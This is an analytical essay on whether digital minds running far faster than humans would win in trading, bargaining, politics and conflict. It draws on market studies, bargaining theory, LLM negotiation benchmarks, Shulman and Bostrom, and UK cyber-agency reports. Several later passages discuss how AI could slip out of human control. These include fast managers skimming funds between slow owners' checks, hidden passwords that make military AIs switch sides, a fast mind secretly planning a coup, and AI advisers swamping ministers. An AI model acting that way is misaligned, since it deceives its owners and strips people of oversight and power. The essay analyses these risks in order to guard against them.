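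The leading firms kept their advantage despite competition. New firms entered during the five years and the leaders kept getting faster, but revenue stayed as concentrated as before. Entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave than established firms.

A fast mind would not necessarily win these races. A human-like mind would have to run at about 20,000 times human speed to react in 10 microseconds. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it would take 200 microseconds to react and would lose to a trading program from 2014. Even in an economy full of ems, simple circuits would probably do this kind of trading, and the ems would earn money by designing the circuits.

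### The price of a 200-millisecond head start

The stock market studies use data more than ten years old, but a newer market sells speed directly. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Since April 2025 it has auctioned a head start for every minute of the day, under a system called Timeboost. As *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026) explains, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the network then carries out the winner's transactions as soon as they arrive and holds everyone else's back for 200 milliseconds.

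Bidding closes 15 seconds before the minute begins, so bidders don't know how prices will move. *TimeBoost* (2025) found that bids predict average profits over longer periods fairly well, but predict profits in the minute being sold very poorly. Firms seem to know what a head start is worth on average, and pay for it in many minutes when it turns out to be worth little.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) found that traders exploiting price differences between Arbitrum and an outside market made an average of $2.54 per trade with the head start and $1.11 without it. The head start may not account for the whole difference, because traders who have paid for it may use it mainly on bigger opportunities. When both halves of a trade happened inside Arbitrum, in a single transaction, 89% of trades were made without the head start. Such trades generally earn less, which makes the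 head start hard to pay for.

Timeboost also shows that a trader who wins a race may not keep the profit. If several bidders know what a head start is worth, they bid close to that amount, and most of the value goes to the network. Something similar happens on modern stock exchanges, which make their money by selling data and speed rather than from trading fees, according to a16z crypto's description of a talk by Budish. A digital mind that paid for fast hardware, or for a place next to the exchange, might hand over much of its gain in the same way.

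### Why the prize is small beside the market

Five billion dollars a year is a lot for a handful of trading firms, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that it is only 0.42 hundredths of a percent of the value traded. At that rate, someone who buys £10,000 of shares loses about 42 pence. That hardly matters for a household's savings, but large investors trade enough to notice. Aquilina and colleagues also estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

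The prize for reacting first is small because the winner gets only the difference between the old price and the new one, and only on the shares that happened to be on offer. That difference averages about half a tick, and a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can move. If good news raises a company's value by 1%, the firm that reacts first makes a few pounds, while existing shareholders share the whole 1% regardless of how fast they think.

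Not all trade works this way. Even among London's largest shares, 78% of trading happened outside races. About half of the high-frequency firms that Baron and colleagues studied reacted much more slowly than the fastest ones, and presumably made their money some other way. Away from exchanges, buyers usually care about price and quality rather than microsecond differences in response time.

One way to tell whether a contest is a race is to look at what the runner-up gets. If a firm that finishes just behind loses the whole sale, only rank matters. If it loses one customer in a hundred, speed is worth about as much as any other small improvement in service. Some contests outside finance come close to races. Two firms that develop the same drug may compete for one patent, and the winner could gain far more than £2. Such a race involves months of thinking, so a mind at speed 1,000 could get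 a long way ahead, at least until it had to wait for an experiment. We can't learn from the trading studies how large these prizes are or how many there will be.

### From profits to a growing share of wealth

The fastest minds can take over an economy only if their owners' wealth grows faster than that of the owners of slower minds. Trading firms look as if they might achieve this. Baron and colleagues checked the public filings of five firms and found yearly trading revenue between 60% and almost 237% of capital. The firms kept between 27% and 65% of that revenue as profit. Technology and other fixed expenses were fairly small, so spending on speed had not eliminated the profits.

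However, a firm can't keep reinvesting at such rates. If it started with $100 million and doubled its money every year, it would have $6.4 billion after six years. To double again, it would have to make $6.4 billion in the seventh year, more than the estimated value of all the latency races in the world's stock markets. Long before then, it would have to put most of its money into ordinary investments, which slow owners can buy too.

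A fixed yearly prize has a limited effect on wealth. Let an owner's wealth W grow at an ordinary rate of return r, plus a prize π from races each year:

dW/dt = r·W + π

If a fast owner and a slow owner both start with W₀, and the slow one never wins a race, the ratio of their wealth rises towards

1 + π / (r·W₀)

and then stops. With $10 billion each, a 5% return and a prize of $200 million a year, the limit is 1.4. The fast owner ends up with 58% of their combined wealth and never gets more. If the prize also grows by 5% a year, the lead keeps widening, but it takes 50 years for the fast owner to become twice as rich as the slow one. An owner who earns an extra 1% a month on everything reaches that point in under six years and keeps pulling away. Selection for speed needs this kind of advantage, a higher return on all of an owner's capital.

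Speed could earn a firm extra profit in ordinary production for a time. A firm that completes a job in ten days instead of thirty can use the same money for three jobs in the time it used to take for one. But other firms can buy speed too, and their competition lowers prices, so customers get most of the benefit. An early lead could last longer if the hardware were scarce or if one firm could keep its methods secret.

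A slow owner can also buy part of a fast firm. Virtu, one of the trading firms in the Swedish data, stated in its prospectus that it had lost money on only one day out of 1,238. Investors could then buy its shares, however slowly they thought. The share price already reflected the expected profits, so they could expect only about an ordinary return for the risk, and the founders kept most of the windfall. But a fast owner who buys shares in another company gets the same ordinary return.

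This works only if fast firms accept outside money and treat their shareholders honestly. Jump Trading, another of the firms whose filings Baron and colleagues studied, never sold shares to the public. Honesty may be the harder problem, because a manager at speed 1,000 has 2.7 subjective years between a slow owner's daily checks. If managers skimmed even 1% a month, the slow owners' share of wealth would keep shrinking, even if their investments did as well as anyone's before the skimming. Slow owners would probably need fast auditors of their own.

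### Interest rates and slow savers

Slow owners can also lend their money to fast ones. Hanson expected interest rates to rise with the speed of uploads, which would require faster uploads to grow their wealth at a rate that matches their speed. A borrower who can turn $100 into $200 in a month will pay well for another $100, however slowly the lender thinks. According to a summary of a later talk by Hanson, the whole economy might double every month. If money grew at that rate, $1,000 would become $4.1 million in a year.

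The same interest looks very different to a fast mind. The table assumes that money doubles every calendar month.

| Speed | Subjective time in a calendar month | Interest per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 409,500% |
| 10 | 10 months | 130% |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 0.8% |

Hanson pointed out that lower apparent rates make saving less attractive to a fast mind with the same values. A mind at speed 1,000 that lives off its capital and spends 1% of it each subjective year gets poorer, because it earns only 0.8% in that time. A person who spends 5% of her capital each calendar year keeps almost all the growth. If fast minds were as impatient as people are, wealth would move from fast minds to slower ones.

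Fast minds might not stay that impatient. They also earn wages, and those that spend least would come to own most of fast minds' wealth. But thrifty minds still have to pay for the computing that keeps them awake. Even if the cost per thought doesn't rise with speed, a mind at speed 1,000 needs 1,000 times as much capital as a mind at speed 1 to pay for its computing out of interest.

However, fast growth need not come from speed. If it comes mainly from em factories, as Hanson later argued, interest rates would still be high and slow lenders would still gain. But most of the growth would have happened without the extra speed, which weakens the case that competition rewards speed.

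High interest rates help only people who have something to lend. Hanson expected copying to push wages down towards the lowest amount that any capable upload would accept, so a person who owned nothing and lived by working could lose nearly all their income. Savers could also get richer while their share of the economy shrank. If the economy doubled every month but a saver's wealth doubled only every two months, because of spending or fees, she would be 64 times richer after a year. The economy would be 4,096 times bigger, so her share of it would be a sixty-fourth of what it was.

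## Working out what speed wins in negotiation

In most deals outside an exchange, two parties settle the terms between themselves. A fast mind could gain an advantage by replying sooner or by thinking more before each reply.

### What a quicker reply is worth

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of two parties bargaining over how to divide a surplus, which is what they gain together by reaching a deal. One party proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-offer. They can go on like this forever, but both would rather have their share sooner.

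As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, the model ignores any threat that a party would not want to carry out. Under fairly mild conditions, only one outcome is then possible. The parties agree on the first offer, and the split depends on how much each would lose by holding out.

In Rubinstein's model, both parties wait equally long between offers, but minds with different speeds might not. Let Δ be the hours a party needs to make a counter-offer, and r its impatience, the hourly rate at which the deal loses value for it. If party 1 rejects an offer and waits for its own turn, whatever it gets then is worth only d₁ = e^(−r₁Δ₁) times what the same thing would be worth to it now. For party 2 the factor is d₂ = e^(−r₂Δ₂).

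Let x be party 1's share when it makes the offer, and y party 2's share when party 2 does. Each party offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

1 − x = d₂ · y

1 − y = d₁ · x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

When the delays are short, 1 − d is close to rΔ, and party 1's share tends to

r₂Δ₂ / (r₁Δ₁ + r₂Δ₂)

Suppose the surplus is $1 million and each party loses 1% of the value of its share for every hour of delay. The slow party needs an hour to reply, and the fast party, which is 1,000 times faster, needs 3.6 seconds. The slow party ends up with about $1,000. If it demanded much more, the fast party could reject the demand and lose almost nothing, while the slow party would have to wait another hour before it could try again.

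| Fast party's speed (slow party = 1) | What makes the parties impatient | Fast party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clock time | 50% |
| 10 | clock time | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | clock time | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | each party's own subjective time | 50% |

Delays unrelated to thinking reduce the fast party's advantage. If each side also needs ten minutes to check documents before every reply, the slow party takes 70 minutes, the fast party takes just over ten, and the fast party's share falls to 87%.

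A more serious problem is that the formula contains only ratios, so it gives the fast party 99.9% even when delay costs next to nothing. At 5% interest a year, an hour's delay on $1 million costs $5.70, and it is hard to believe that anyone would give up half a million dollars to avoid that loss.

The theory doesn't really require the faster party to get a larger share. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay costs less than 1%, any division can be a stable outcome. The same reasoning works when the delays are unequal. Suppose negotiators over the $1 million move in steps of $1,000, and both expect an even split. The slow party will refuse $499,000 as long as waiting for its next turn costs it less than $1,000. If waiting costs 5% a year, it can take up to two weeks to reply before the delay costs that much. In an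 economy that doubles every month, it has about two hours.

Binmore and colleagues thought this problem would seldom arise, because people usually divide money more finely than they measure the cost of delay. That seems doubtful when a delay costs $5.70 in a million-dollar deal. So at today's interest rates, custom could easily protect a slow negotiator who answers within the day, though in Hanson's fast-growing economy it would protect only those who answer within an hour or two.

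### Whose clock sets the impatience

For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's wait for an answer feels like nearly six weeks. An emulation would presumably inherit a person's dislike of waiting. If it discounts by subjective time, its discount rate r is 1,000 times higher, which exactly cancels the advantage of its shorter reply time and makes the split equal again.

The slow party gains surprisingly little when the fast party's impatience only partly cancels its speed advantage. If impatience rises as s^k, where s is the fast party's relative speed, the fast party's share is 1/(1 + s^(k−1)). For a party 1,000 times faster, that share is 97% when k is 0.5 and 67% when k is 0.9.

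In business, there are good reasons to expect a fast mind's impatience to depend on calendar time rather than subjective time. The mind can pause or do other work while it waits. It may be negotiating for an owner who cares only about interest, which accrues at the same rate for everyone. Even an impatient mind that negotiates for itself can borrow money today against a deal it expects to sign next week, so it needn't accept worse terms to get cash early. Subjective impatience is more plausible when the mind wants something it can't borrow, such as an end to work it finds miserable.

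Fear of losing the deal also depends on calendar time. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares impatience with the risk that talks break down as reasons to settle. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of two firms that haggle over the returns from a new technology until an outsider discovers a better one. If breakdown leaves both sides with nothing, its hourly probability adds to each party's r. Suppose a fast party runs at speed 1,000 and its impatience depends entirely on subjective time. If the risk of breakdown is as large as the slow party's impatience, the fast party's share rises from 50% to 67%, and if the risk is ten times as large, the share rises to 92%.

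The cost of running a mind while it bargains works differently, because it doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Rubinstein also studied parties who pay a fixed sum for each period of delay, and found that the party with the lower cost takes everything or nearly everything, however small the difference. At a flat cost per thought, a reply costs the same at any speed, so neither side has an edge and many splits are possible. If fast thinking cost even slightly more per thought, the slow side should win almost the whole surplus. A theory in which a fraction of a cent can decide who gets a million dollars is a poor guide to real negotiations, which is a reason to be wary of the 99.9% too.

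Real negotiators also don't know how badly the other side wants the deal, and a quick reply can reveal this. Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Fong and Caio Waisman of 5.9 million eBay listings from 2012 and 2013. Buyers took 6.1 hours on average to make a counter-offer. Sellers were 5% more likely to accept when buyers took twice as long as average. Sellers who took twice as long got 74 cents more when they sold, relative to the buyer's first offer, but the item was 4.4% less likely to sell.

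A fast mind that holds back its reply for six hours gains only thinking time from its speed. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1992) analyses bargaining in which neither side knows whether a deal is worth making. Waiting is expensive, so it can show that a party is in a strong position. If the expense comes from interest or business lost during the wait, a faster mind can't show its strength any sooner.

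### Thinking longer before each reply

In Rubinstein's model, neither side can out-think the other, because the model follows the mathematician John Nash in assuming that both are highly rational and equally skilled. Hanson believes out-thinking matters a great deal. He argues that the more important a negotiation or argument between ems is, the more each side can gain from a faster mind. This is one reason he expects the leaders of organisations to run faster than their staff.

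He also expects faster minds to be harder to read. To a mind at speed 1,000, an expression that crosses someone's face for half a second lasts more than eight minutes. In the 0.2 seconds a person takes to react, the fast mind has over three minutes to choose its own expression. But uploads may not need speed to hide their feelings. Hanson suggested in Extropy that they might control their faces more directly than people do. And negotiators who exchange written drafts don't see each other's faces.

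The value of extra thought must depend on what there is to think about. In a house sale, the main unknowns are the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay, and six more subjective weeks won't reveal either. With a 400-page trade agreement, a fast mind could use the time to test every clause against every other and look for concessions that matter little to it. A slow party with the same budget could do much of this preparation by assigning a thousand copies to different clauses, though the copies would be worse at following a long chain of moves and replies.

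Experiments with AI agents give some idea of how much an agent gains in negotiation by thinking better. But they vary the model, its information or its bargaining position, so they don't isolate the effect of speed.

In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 13 language models negotiated with the same six families of computer-run counterpart. The counterparts behaved almost identically towards all 13 models in the early rounds. On each of four measures of bargaining behaviour, the choice of model explained 2 to 8 times as much of the variation as the family of counterpart did.

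*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models of different tiers bargain with each other over supply contracts when one side knew something the other didn't. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretically ideal bargainer, and after a deduction for delay they kept only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% for the ideal. Model tier strongly affected the surplus before the deduction but only weakly affected it afterward. Settling in 1.25 rounds instead of 2.98 saves as much time as replying 2.4 times as fast, so a slower mind could finish before a faster one by knowing when to stop haggling.

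In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that were told the other side's preferences understood them accurately and early on, but didn't reliably get better deals. The informed side often gave things up for too little in return. Opening offers influenced the final terms more than each side's preferences did. When agents had to deliberate further by stating what they wanted in exchange for each concession, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

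*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) is the hardest result to reconcile with Rubinstein's model. It varied the time pressure on buyers and sellers and the quality of their alternatives to a deal, and the language models playing them mostly ignored both. Sellers in a weak position still opened at extreme prices, and models tended to concede more from strong positions than from weak ones. An agent that ignores time pressure won't give up 99.9% of the surplus to a faster opponent, though it may lose money in other ways. These were 2025 models, including OpenAI's small o4-mini, and today's models may well have learned to use their leverage.

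A cleaner test would put the same model on both sides and give one side ten times as many thinking tokens before each reply. A second run would give both sides the same number of thinking tokens but have one reply sooner.

### Final offers and rules made in advance

A slow party can try to avoid exchanging offers by making one offer and refusing to discuss it, but it is hard to convince the other side that the offer is final. Muthoo quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's example of union leaders who stir up their members to expect $2 an hour, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted $1.60. Making it painful to back down makes the threat believable, but it risks a stalemate if the employer has done the same.

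Speed can turn this tactic against the slow side. In the doctoral thesis *Bargaining Theory* (1988), Muthoo showed that when parties can commit to a position but lose something by backing down, whoever makes the first offer generally takes the entire surplus. This can happen even if the first party would lose little by backing down and the second would lose a lot. If nothing determines who makes the first offer, the faster party will make it.

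Frequent chances to issue an ultimatum can be a weakness, however. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) models a dispute in which each party may be bluffing and one of them occasionally gets the chance to force a ruling. A party with a genuine case would take the first chance it got, so each one it passes up looks like evidence of a bluff. When bluffing is very likely and many different demands are possible, that party's share tends to

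r₂ / (max(r₁, γ₁) + r₂)

where γ₁ is how often its chances arrive. With equal impatience, a party whose chances arrive at nine times the rate r gets only 10%. A fast mind that could call for a ruling at any moment would therefore find it hard to bluff. Courts keep their own calendars, though, so its speed may not change γ₁ much.

Binding rules work better if the slow side makes them before it knows whom it will face. A city that must by law buy from the lowest sealed bidder has nothing to haggle over, and a fast supplier can't commit first. The supplier can still study the rules, though. At speed 1,000 it has 2.7 subjective years per calendar day to look for loopholes, and the city can't close any that the supplier finds until the council next meets. A simple rule about price should withstand this search better than one with a long list of exceptions.

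### Refusing to reply before a fixed date

In Rubinstein's model, a slow party that simply answers late does worse, because it lengthens its own Δ, the time between rejecting an offer and making a counteroffer. A timetable helps the slow party only if it also delays the fast party's next offer. Muthoo's imaginary house buyer and seller can talk only once a day, before work, so whichever of them rejects an offer has to wait a day to make a counteroffer. Under that rule, minds with very different speeds would split the surplus equally if they were equally impatient per hour.

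A slow party that controls the timetable could get more than half. Suppose it reads offers only at nine each morning and takes until ten to send a counter-offer. The fast party can reject that counter-offer instantly, but the slow party won't read a new offer until nine the next day. The fast party's effective reply time is 23 hours and the slow party's is one, so the formula gives the slow party 96%.

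But with a new offer already in the inbox at five past ten, both sides would gain if the slow party opened it ahead of schedule. Binmore and colleagues raise the same objection to any fixed schedule of offers, since a party that could answer sooner would do so. The slow party needs something that prevents it from opening the offer early, such as a board that can legally meet only on certain days.

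A final deadline is dangerous for the slow party if nothing controls the offers made before it. The fast party can wait until the last minute and send an offer that leaves the slow party time to accept or refuse but not to counter. The slow party can avoid this by requiring both sides to submit sealed demands at the same moment, a procedure Nash analysed in 1953. Many splits are possible, but if both sides are slightly unsure how large the surplus is and equally willing to take risks, any agreement they reach should be close to an even split. Neither side replies to the other's demand, so replying faster is no longer an advantage, but the fast party still has more time to prepare.

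### Rival buyers

In Muthoo's example, a seller would accept as little as £50,000 for her house and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient and reply equally fast, they would settle at £60,000. A firm offer of £59,000 from someone else wouldn't raise that price, because the seller would never take it over £60,000.

The same offer, which is useless against an equally fast buyer, is worth a lot against one 1,000 times as fast. Without it, by Rubinstein's formula, the fast buyer would take 99.9% of the £20,000 surplus and pay £50,020. The rival offer lets the seller credibly refuse anything below £59,000, which can secure almost half of the surplus.

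If two buyers each value the house at £70,000 and compete freely, the price should rise to about £70,000 however fast they think. This works only if the buyers are real rivals, which two copies with the same owner are not. Binmore and colleagues' simple two-party result can also break down when three or more parties bargain, as it does when they form coalitions.

### Hiring a fast agent

A slow party can also hire a mind as fast as its opponent. At the $1-an-hour rate from the energy estimates, 40 hours of human-speed thinking costs about $40 in electricity at speed 1,000, if the cost per thought stays flat. Even several times that price would be small compared with a million-dollar deal. With equally fast negotiators and equally patient owners, the split in Rubinstein's model returns to half.

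The agent has to be free to reject offers by itself. If it must ask a human who takes an hour to answer, its reply time is an hour again. Its owner could set a minimum price in advance, which would also let the agent truthfully say that it can't go lower.

It is harder to ensure that the agent is loyal. An owner can compare a single price with a few outside quotes, but checking a long contract would probably require a fast auditor, as would checking the managers of fast firms. A slow em could avoid this problem by negotiating for itself. Hanson suggests that ems with very different speeds could talk naturally if the slow one moved temporarily to faster hardware, so it would pay for the extra speed only during the talks.

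## Judging what speed is worth in politics and conflict

Citizens can't walk away from a law that a majority has passed, as they could from a deal. A fast faction in politics therefore needs only enough votes, offices or weapons to bind the rest without their agreement, and speed might help it get them before slower people have organised.

### Moving before rivals have met

Suppose a government publishes a 300-page bill at nine in the morning and takes amendments until five. Each member of a faction at speed 1,000 has 8,000 subjective hours to work, or about four years of full-time work. The faction could offer a complete alternative by noon and answer every objection within seconds, and its text might become the starting point because nobody else has had time to write one. But human members need ten hours to read the original bill alone, at two minutes a page, and they have good reason to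 vote against an amendment they haven't read. If the rules also fix the final text a week before the vote, the faction loses most of its head start.

How quickly a faction can build a coalition depends on who its partners are. In a council of 101 members, a leader needs 50 others for a majority. If each deal takes half an hour of talk at human speed and depends on the deal before it, 50 deals with human partners take 25 hours, however fast the leader thinks. If the leader and partners all run at 1,000 times human speed, the deals take 90 seconds. The fast members could therefore agree among themselves before the slow ones had heard anything, but this gives them a majority only if they already hold 51 seats. If the deals don't depend on one another, a leader with 50 human-speed copies can talk to all 50 people at once and finish in half an hour.

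Early coalitions can also break up. When three parties divide £300 million by majority vote, for example, A and B might agree to take £150 million each. C can then offer B £160 million and keep £140 million, and A can outbid C in turn. Any division can be outbid until the vote, so making the last offer is better than making the first. If B and C have agreed on £150 million each and A is fast enough to make an offer that nobody has time to counter, A can promise C £151 million and keep £149 million instead of getting nothing. But C has to be willing to break its word, and a party that does so may struggle to find partners next time.

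A faction might also look for loopholes in the law. Schneier argues in *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* that systems of government designed in the eighteenth century are too easy to "hack" and can't keep up with fast-changing technology. If a faction finds one loophole every 100 days and the legislature takes 90 days to close it, 0.9 loopholes are open on average. If the faction works a thousand times faster, it finds one every 2.4 hours, and 900 are open at once. The real number would be lower, because any body of law has a limited number of loopholes. A thousand slow copies of a digital mind could search just as well by taking a chapter each. The legislature can have its own digital minds search a bill for loopholes before it passes.

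Speed could help most with a secret plan to seize power. Suppose the planning takes 4,000 hours. Ten people working full time need ten weeks, and if there is a 5% chance of a leak each week, the authorities have a 40% chance of finding out before the plan is ready. One mind at speed 1,000 could do the planning in four hours. At the same weekly risk, the chance of a leak would be about 0.1%, and probably less because nobody else would need to know. But someone still has to carry out the plan, and coup plotters usually need soldiers and officials to go along with them.

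### Fast bosses and high status

Hanson expects powerful ems to run fast. He thinks a single very fast em might hold the top thousand management jobs in a large organisation. If cost per thought stays the same at higher speeds, this em would cost no more than a thousand separate managers and would save the time they would spend coordinating, but its skills would fit each job less well. The front-line managers might all report to this boss, speeding up temporarily for meetings. They might also have to let the boss inspect their emotions directly, while the boss kept its feelings hidden.

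Hanson also expects status to follow speed. Faster ems would tend to be richer, host the meetings, hear news first and find it easier to coordinate in contests with slower ems. Slow ems would seem close to death, since an em at a millionth of human speed would experience only about a minute of an em age that lasted two calendar years. Because ems would cluster at a few standard speeds, these status differences would resemble a class system, and a slow em couldn't join a higher class just by briefly renting fast hardware. He makes an exception for a few slow ems whom others trust to manage money over long periods.

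In most of this picture, ems are fast because they already have power or money. Bosses run fast because their decisions matter more, and rich ems run fast because they can afford it. Buying speed wouldn't automatically bring an em a job or a fortune. Easier coordination is the main exception, since it could help a group of fast ems win power they didn't already have. The picture also fits a firm better than a country, because a firm's owners can appoint a fast boss without asking the staff, while a democratic leader needs votes.

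### Votes go to minds, not thoughts

Shulman and Bostrom treat speed mainly as a way for a digital mind to get more life out of each dollar. They expect political control to come from population size. If digital minds have equal rights and can copy themselves freely, they could soon form an enormous majority with the power to change taxes, benefits and property law. Shulman and Bostrom mention speed only briefly when discussing politics, where they ask how to protect humans who are "outnumbered and outpaced" by machines.

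If every mind has one vote, a faction can get more votes by running more minds at a lower speed. The processors that run one mind at 1,000 times human speed could run a thousand copies at human speed, which would have a thousand votes. The copies could also run much more slowly and still vote. At a millionth of human speed, a mind has about two subjective minutes in a four-year term, which is enough to fill in a ballot paper. The same processors could run a billion minds at that speed, although each would need its own memory. Under ordinary voting rules, a faction that wanted to win elections would buy copies and run them as slowly as the law allowed.

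In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who creates such minds. As one possible change, their earlier paper suggests making anyone who creates duplicates share a single vote with them. A thousand copies would then have about a thousandth of a vote each, and neither copying nor speed would add to a faction's total.

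A faction could still try to control how other minds vote. In the June 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman warns that political rights are "empty shells" for an AI that always votes as its creator wants. Such rights would also give the creator more power to reshape society.

Persuading human voters requires a lot of thinking, but the thinking doesn't have to be fast. Suppose a campaign wants a 20-minute conversation with each of a million people. One mind at speed 1,000 could finish in two weeks by switching between a thousand simultaneous conversations, and a thousand copies at speed 1 could finish in the same time. The fast mind might be better at carrying lessons from one conversation to the next, but it couldn't shorten the 20 minutes that each voter needs.

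### Waiting for elections, courts and parliaments

A fast faction that is out of office can spend thousands of subjective years preparing for the next election, but it can't make the election come any sooner.

If the faction is already in office, faster technological change helps it because more can happen before the next election. In the second part of the interview, which 80,000 Hours published in July 2024, Shulman discussed how a government might use powerful new technology to entrench itself before voters could remove it. He suggested that countries might need more frequent elections if technological change became ten or a hundred times faster. To keep the amount of change per term the same, a four-year term would have to shrink to about five months if change were ten times faster, or 15 days if it were a hundred times faster. The 15-day term would be shorter than the 25 working days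 Britain allows between the end of a parliament and polling day.

Shorter terms are also hard to introduce. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, pointed out that the United States would probably need a constitutional amendment to shorten them, whereas a majority in the British Parliament could call an early election. But a parliamentary majority that benefits from the current timetable has little reason to call one.

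Economic power could shift a great deal between elections. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for a production process that takes a fixed amount of calendar time and would stop fast growth, but had found no good candidate. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson suggests it might, it would double 48 times in a four-year term. A small group that captured most of the growth could own nearly everything by the next election without breaking any law.

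Courts have a similar problem. If a judge takes 30 days to hear an urgent case, an official at speed 1,000 has 82 subjective years in which to act before the ruling. Shulman therefore thinks that rules on the use of AI may need very rapid judicial supervision. A country could also automatically suspend a disputed order until a judge rules on it, so that the fast side has to wait too. But the slow side could then delay sensible decisions just by disputing them.

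Legislatures can make a fast faction wait by requiring several readings of a bill on different days. The faction's best way around this is to have decisions made elsewhere, which it could do by using emergency powers, asking the legislature to delegate the details to an agency, or settling matters by private contract. The delay therefore limits the faction only as long as the legislature keeps the important decisions for itself.

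### Weapons, offices and property

Thinking faster doesn't make a general's troops and fuel move faster. A faction without weapons still has to wait until it can build them, buy them or persuade the people who control them.

Software could remove much of that delay. Shulman argues that democracy depends partly on soldiers and officials who would refuse to support a coup, and that AI could suddenly replace many of them. He wants military AIs that reject illegal orders and resist illegal reprogramming. Otherwise, someone could take over an automated army by changing its loyalties. Shulman also worries about hidden passwords that would make an AI switch sides. A seizure of power might then take only seconds, but whoever had the password would succeed no matter how fast they thought.

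Bostrom and Shulman point out that a digital economy is also a more tempting target than a human one. Massacring a human population destroys the country's production, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware and put it to work. The more of a country's wealth and defence runs on software, the less a fast faction has to wait until it has physical force. Still, Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow until one side has overwhelming military superiority may be more likely than a costly immediate attack. Such a race depends on how quickly each side can build factories and reach new resources, as well as on how quickly it thinks.

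The same paper warns that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening at their historical intervals, but in digital time, an ordinary human life would contain far too many of them to survive. For example, a country that has one revolution a century would have one every five weeks at speed 1,000, or about 800 in an 80-year life. But the intervals may not shrink that much, because some causes of revolution, such as food shortages and ageing rulers, don't speed up when people think faster. Debt crises might speed up, if fast minds do most of the borrowing and lending.

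Slow people would at least start with most of the offices and property. Speed alone can't give a fast faction either, but its members can become advisers to those in office. Shulman expects that if the law requires humans to make certain decisions, they will often just approve whatever their AI advisers propose. A minister who spends five minutes on each paper can get through 96 in an eight-hour day. If fast advisers send 10,000 a day, the minister has less than three seconds for each. The minister could sign only what there is time to read, but then the department would move at human speed, and a rival country might not accept the same delay.

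Property is safer as long as courts and police protect it, but that protection might have to last a million subjective years per calendar year, as the fastest minds experience time. Shulman thinks humans could stay secure if the AIs wanted them to survive and took care that later changes didn't undo the arrangement. Slow owners would therefore depend on what the fast minds wanted, and would have to get those wants right early, while they still controlled how such minds were built.

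### Evidence from cyberattacks

Nobody has tested a fast political faction against a slow one. Cyberattacks are a partial substitute for such a test. They show how human organisations cope with attackers that act at machine speed, but they can't show whether voters, judges or soldiers would support a fast faction.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software that security teams had designed to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Established security practices still worked, but organisations that neglected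 the basics now had less margin for error.

This suggests that slow organisations can hold out against fast attackers if they prepare in advance, but it doesn't show how much speed itself contributed. An attacker with a cheap tool can also try many more targets and keep trying for longer, which is an advantage of scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also emphasised scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he blamed the danger on old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit in huge numbers.

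Horne added that AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses faster. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in its core in one month. However, a fix protects an organisation only once someone installs it. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have to keep the hospital or bank running, so they can't risk breaking things as attackers can.

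To see when the attacker's speed matters, suppose a software company announces a weakness and an organisation takes 20 days to install the fix.

| Time attackers need | Exposure if the fix takes 20 days | Exposure if the fix takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | none | none |
| 1 day | 19 days | none |
| 1 hour | almost 20 days | 3 hours |

Cutting the attack time from 30 days to one does great damage to the organisation that takes 20 days. Cutting it again to an hour makes little difference to that organisation, because its own delay already causes almost all of its exposure. The organisation that takes four hours is safe until attackers need only an hour. In politics, too, a slow institution might already be so exposed that a faction gains little by going from speed 100 to speed 1,000.

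The finding that attackers use nothing new may not hold for long. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC published a more pessimistic assessment after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours and connect fewer of their systems to the internet. The result weakens the case that ordinary good practice will always be enough, although a real company, unlike a test network, has staff watching for intruders.

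### Machine speed in war games

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) studied military speed more directly in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They ran a war game in which the players' forces included AI and autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. This was one exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. In the game, speed endangered both sides rather than bringing victory to the faster one.

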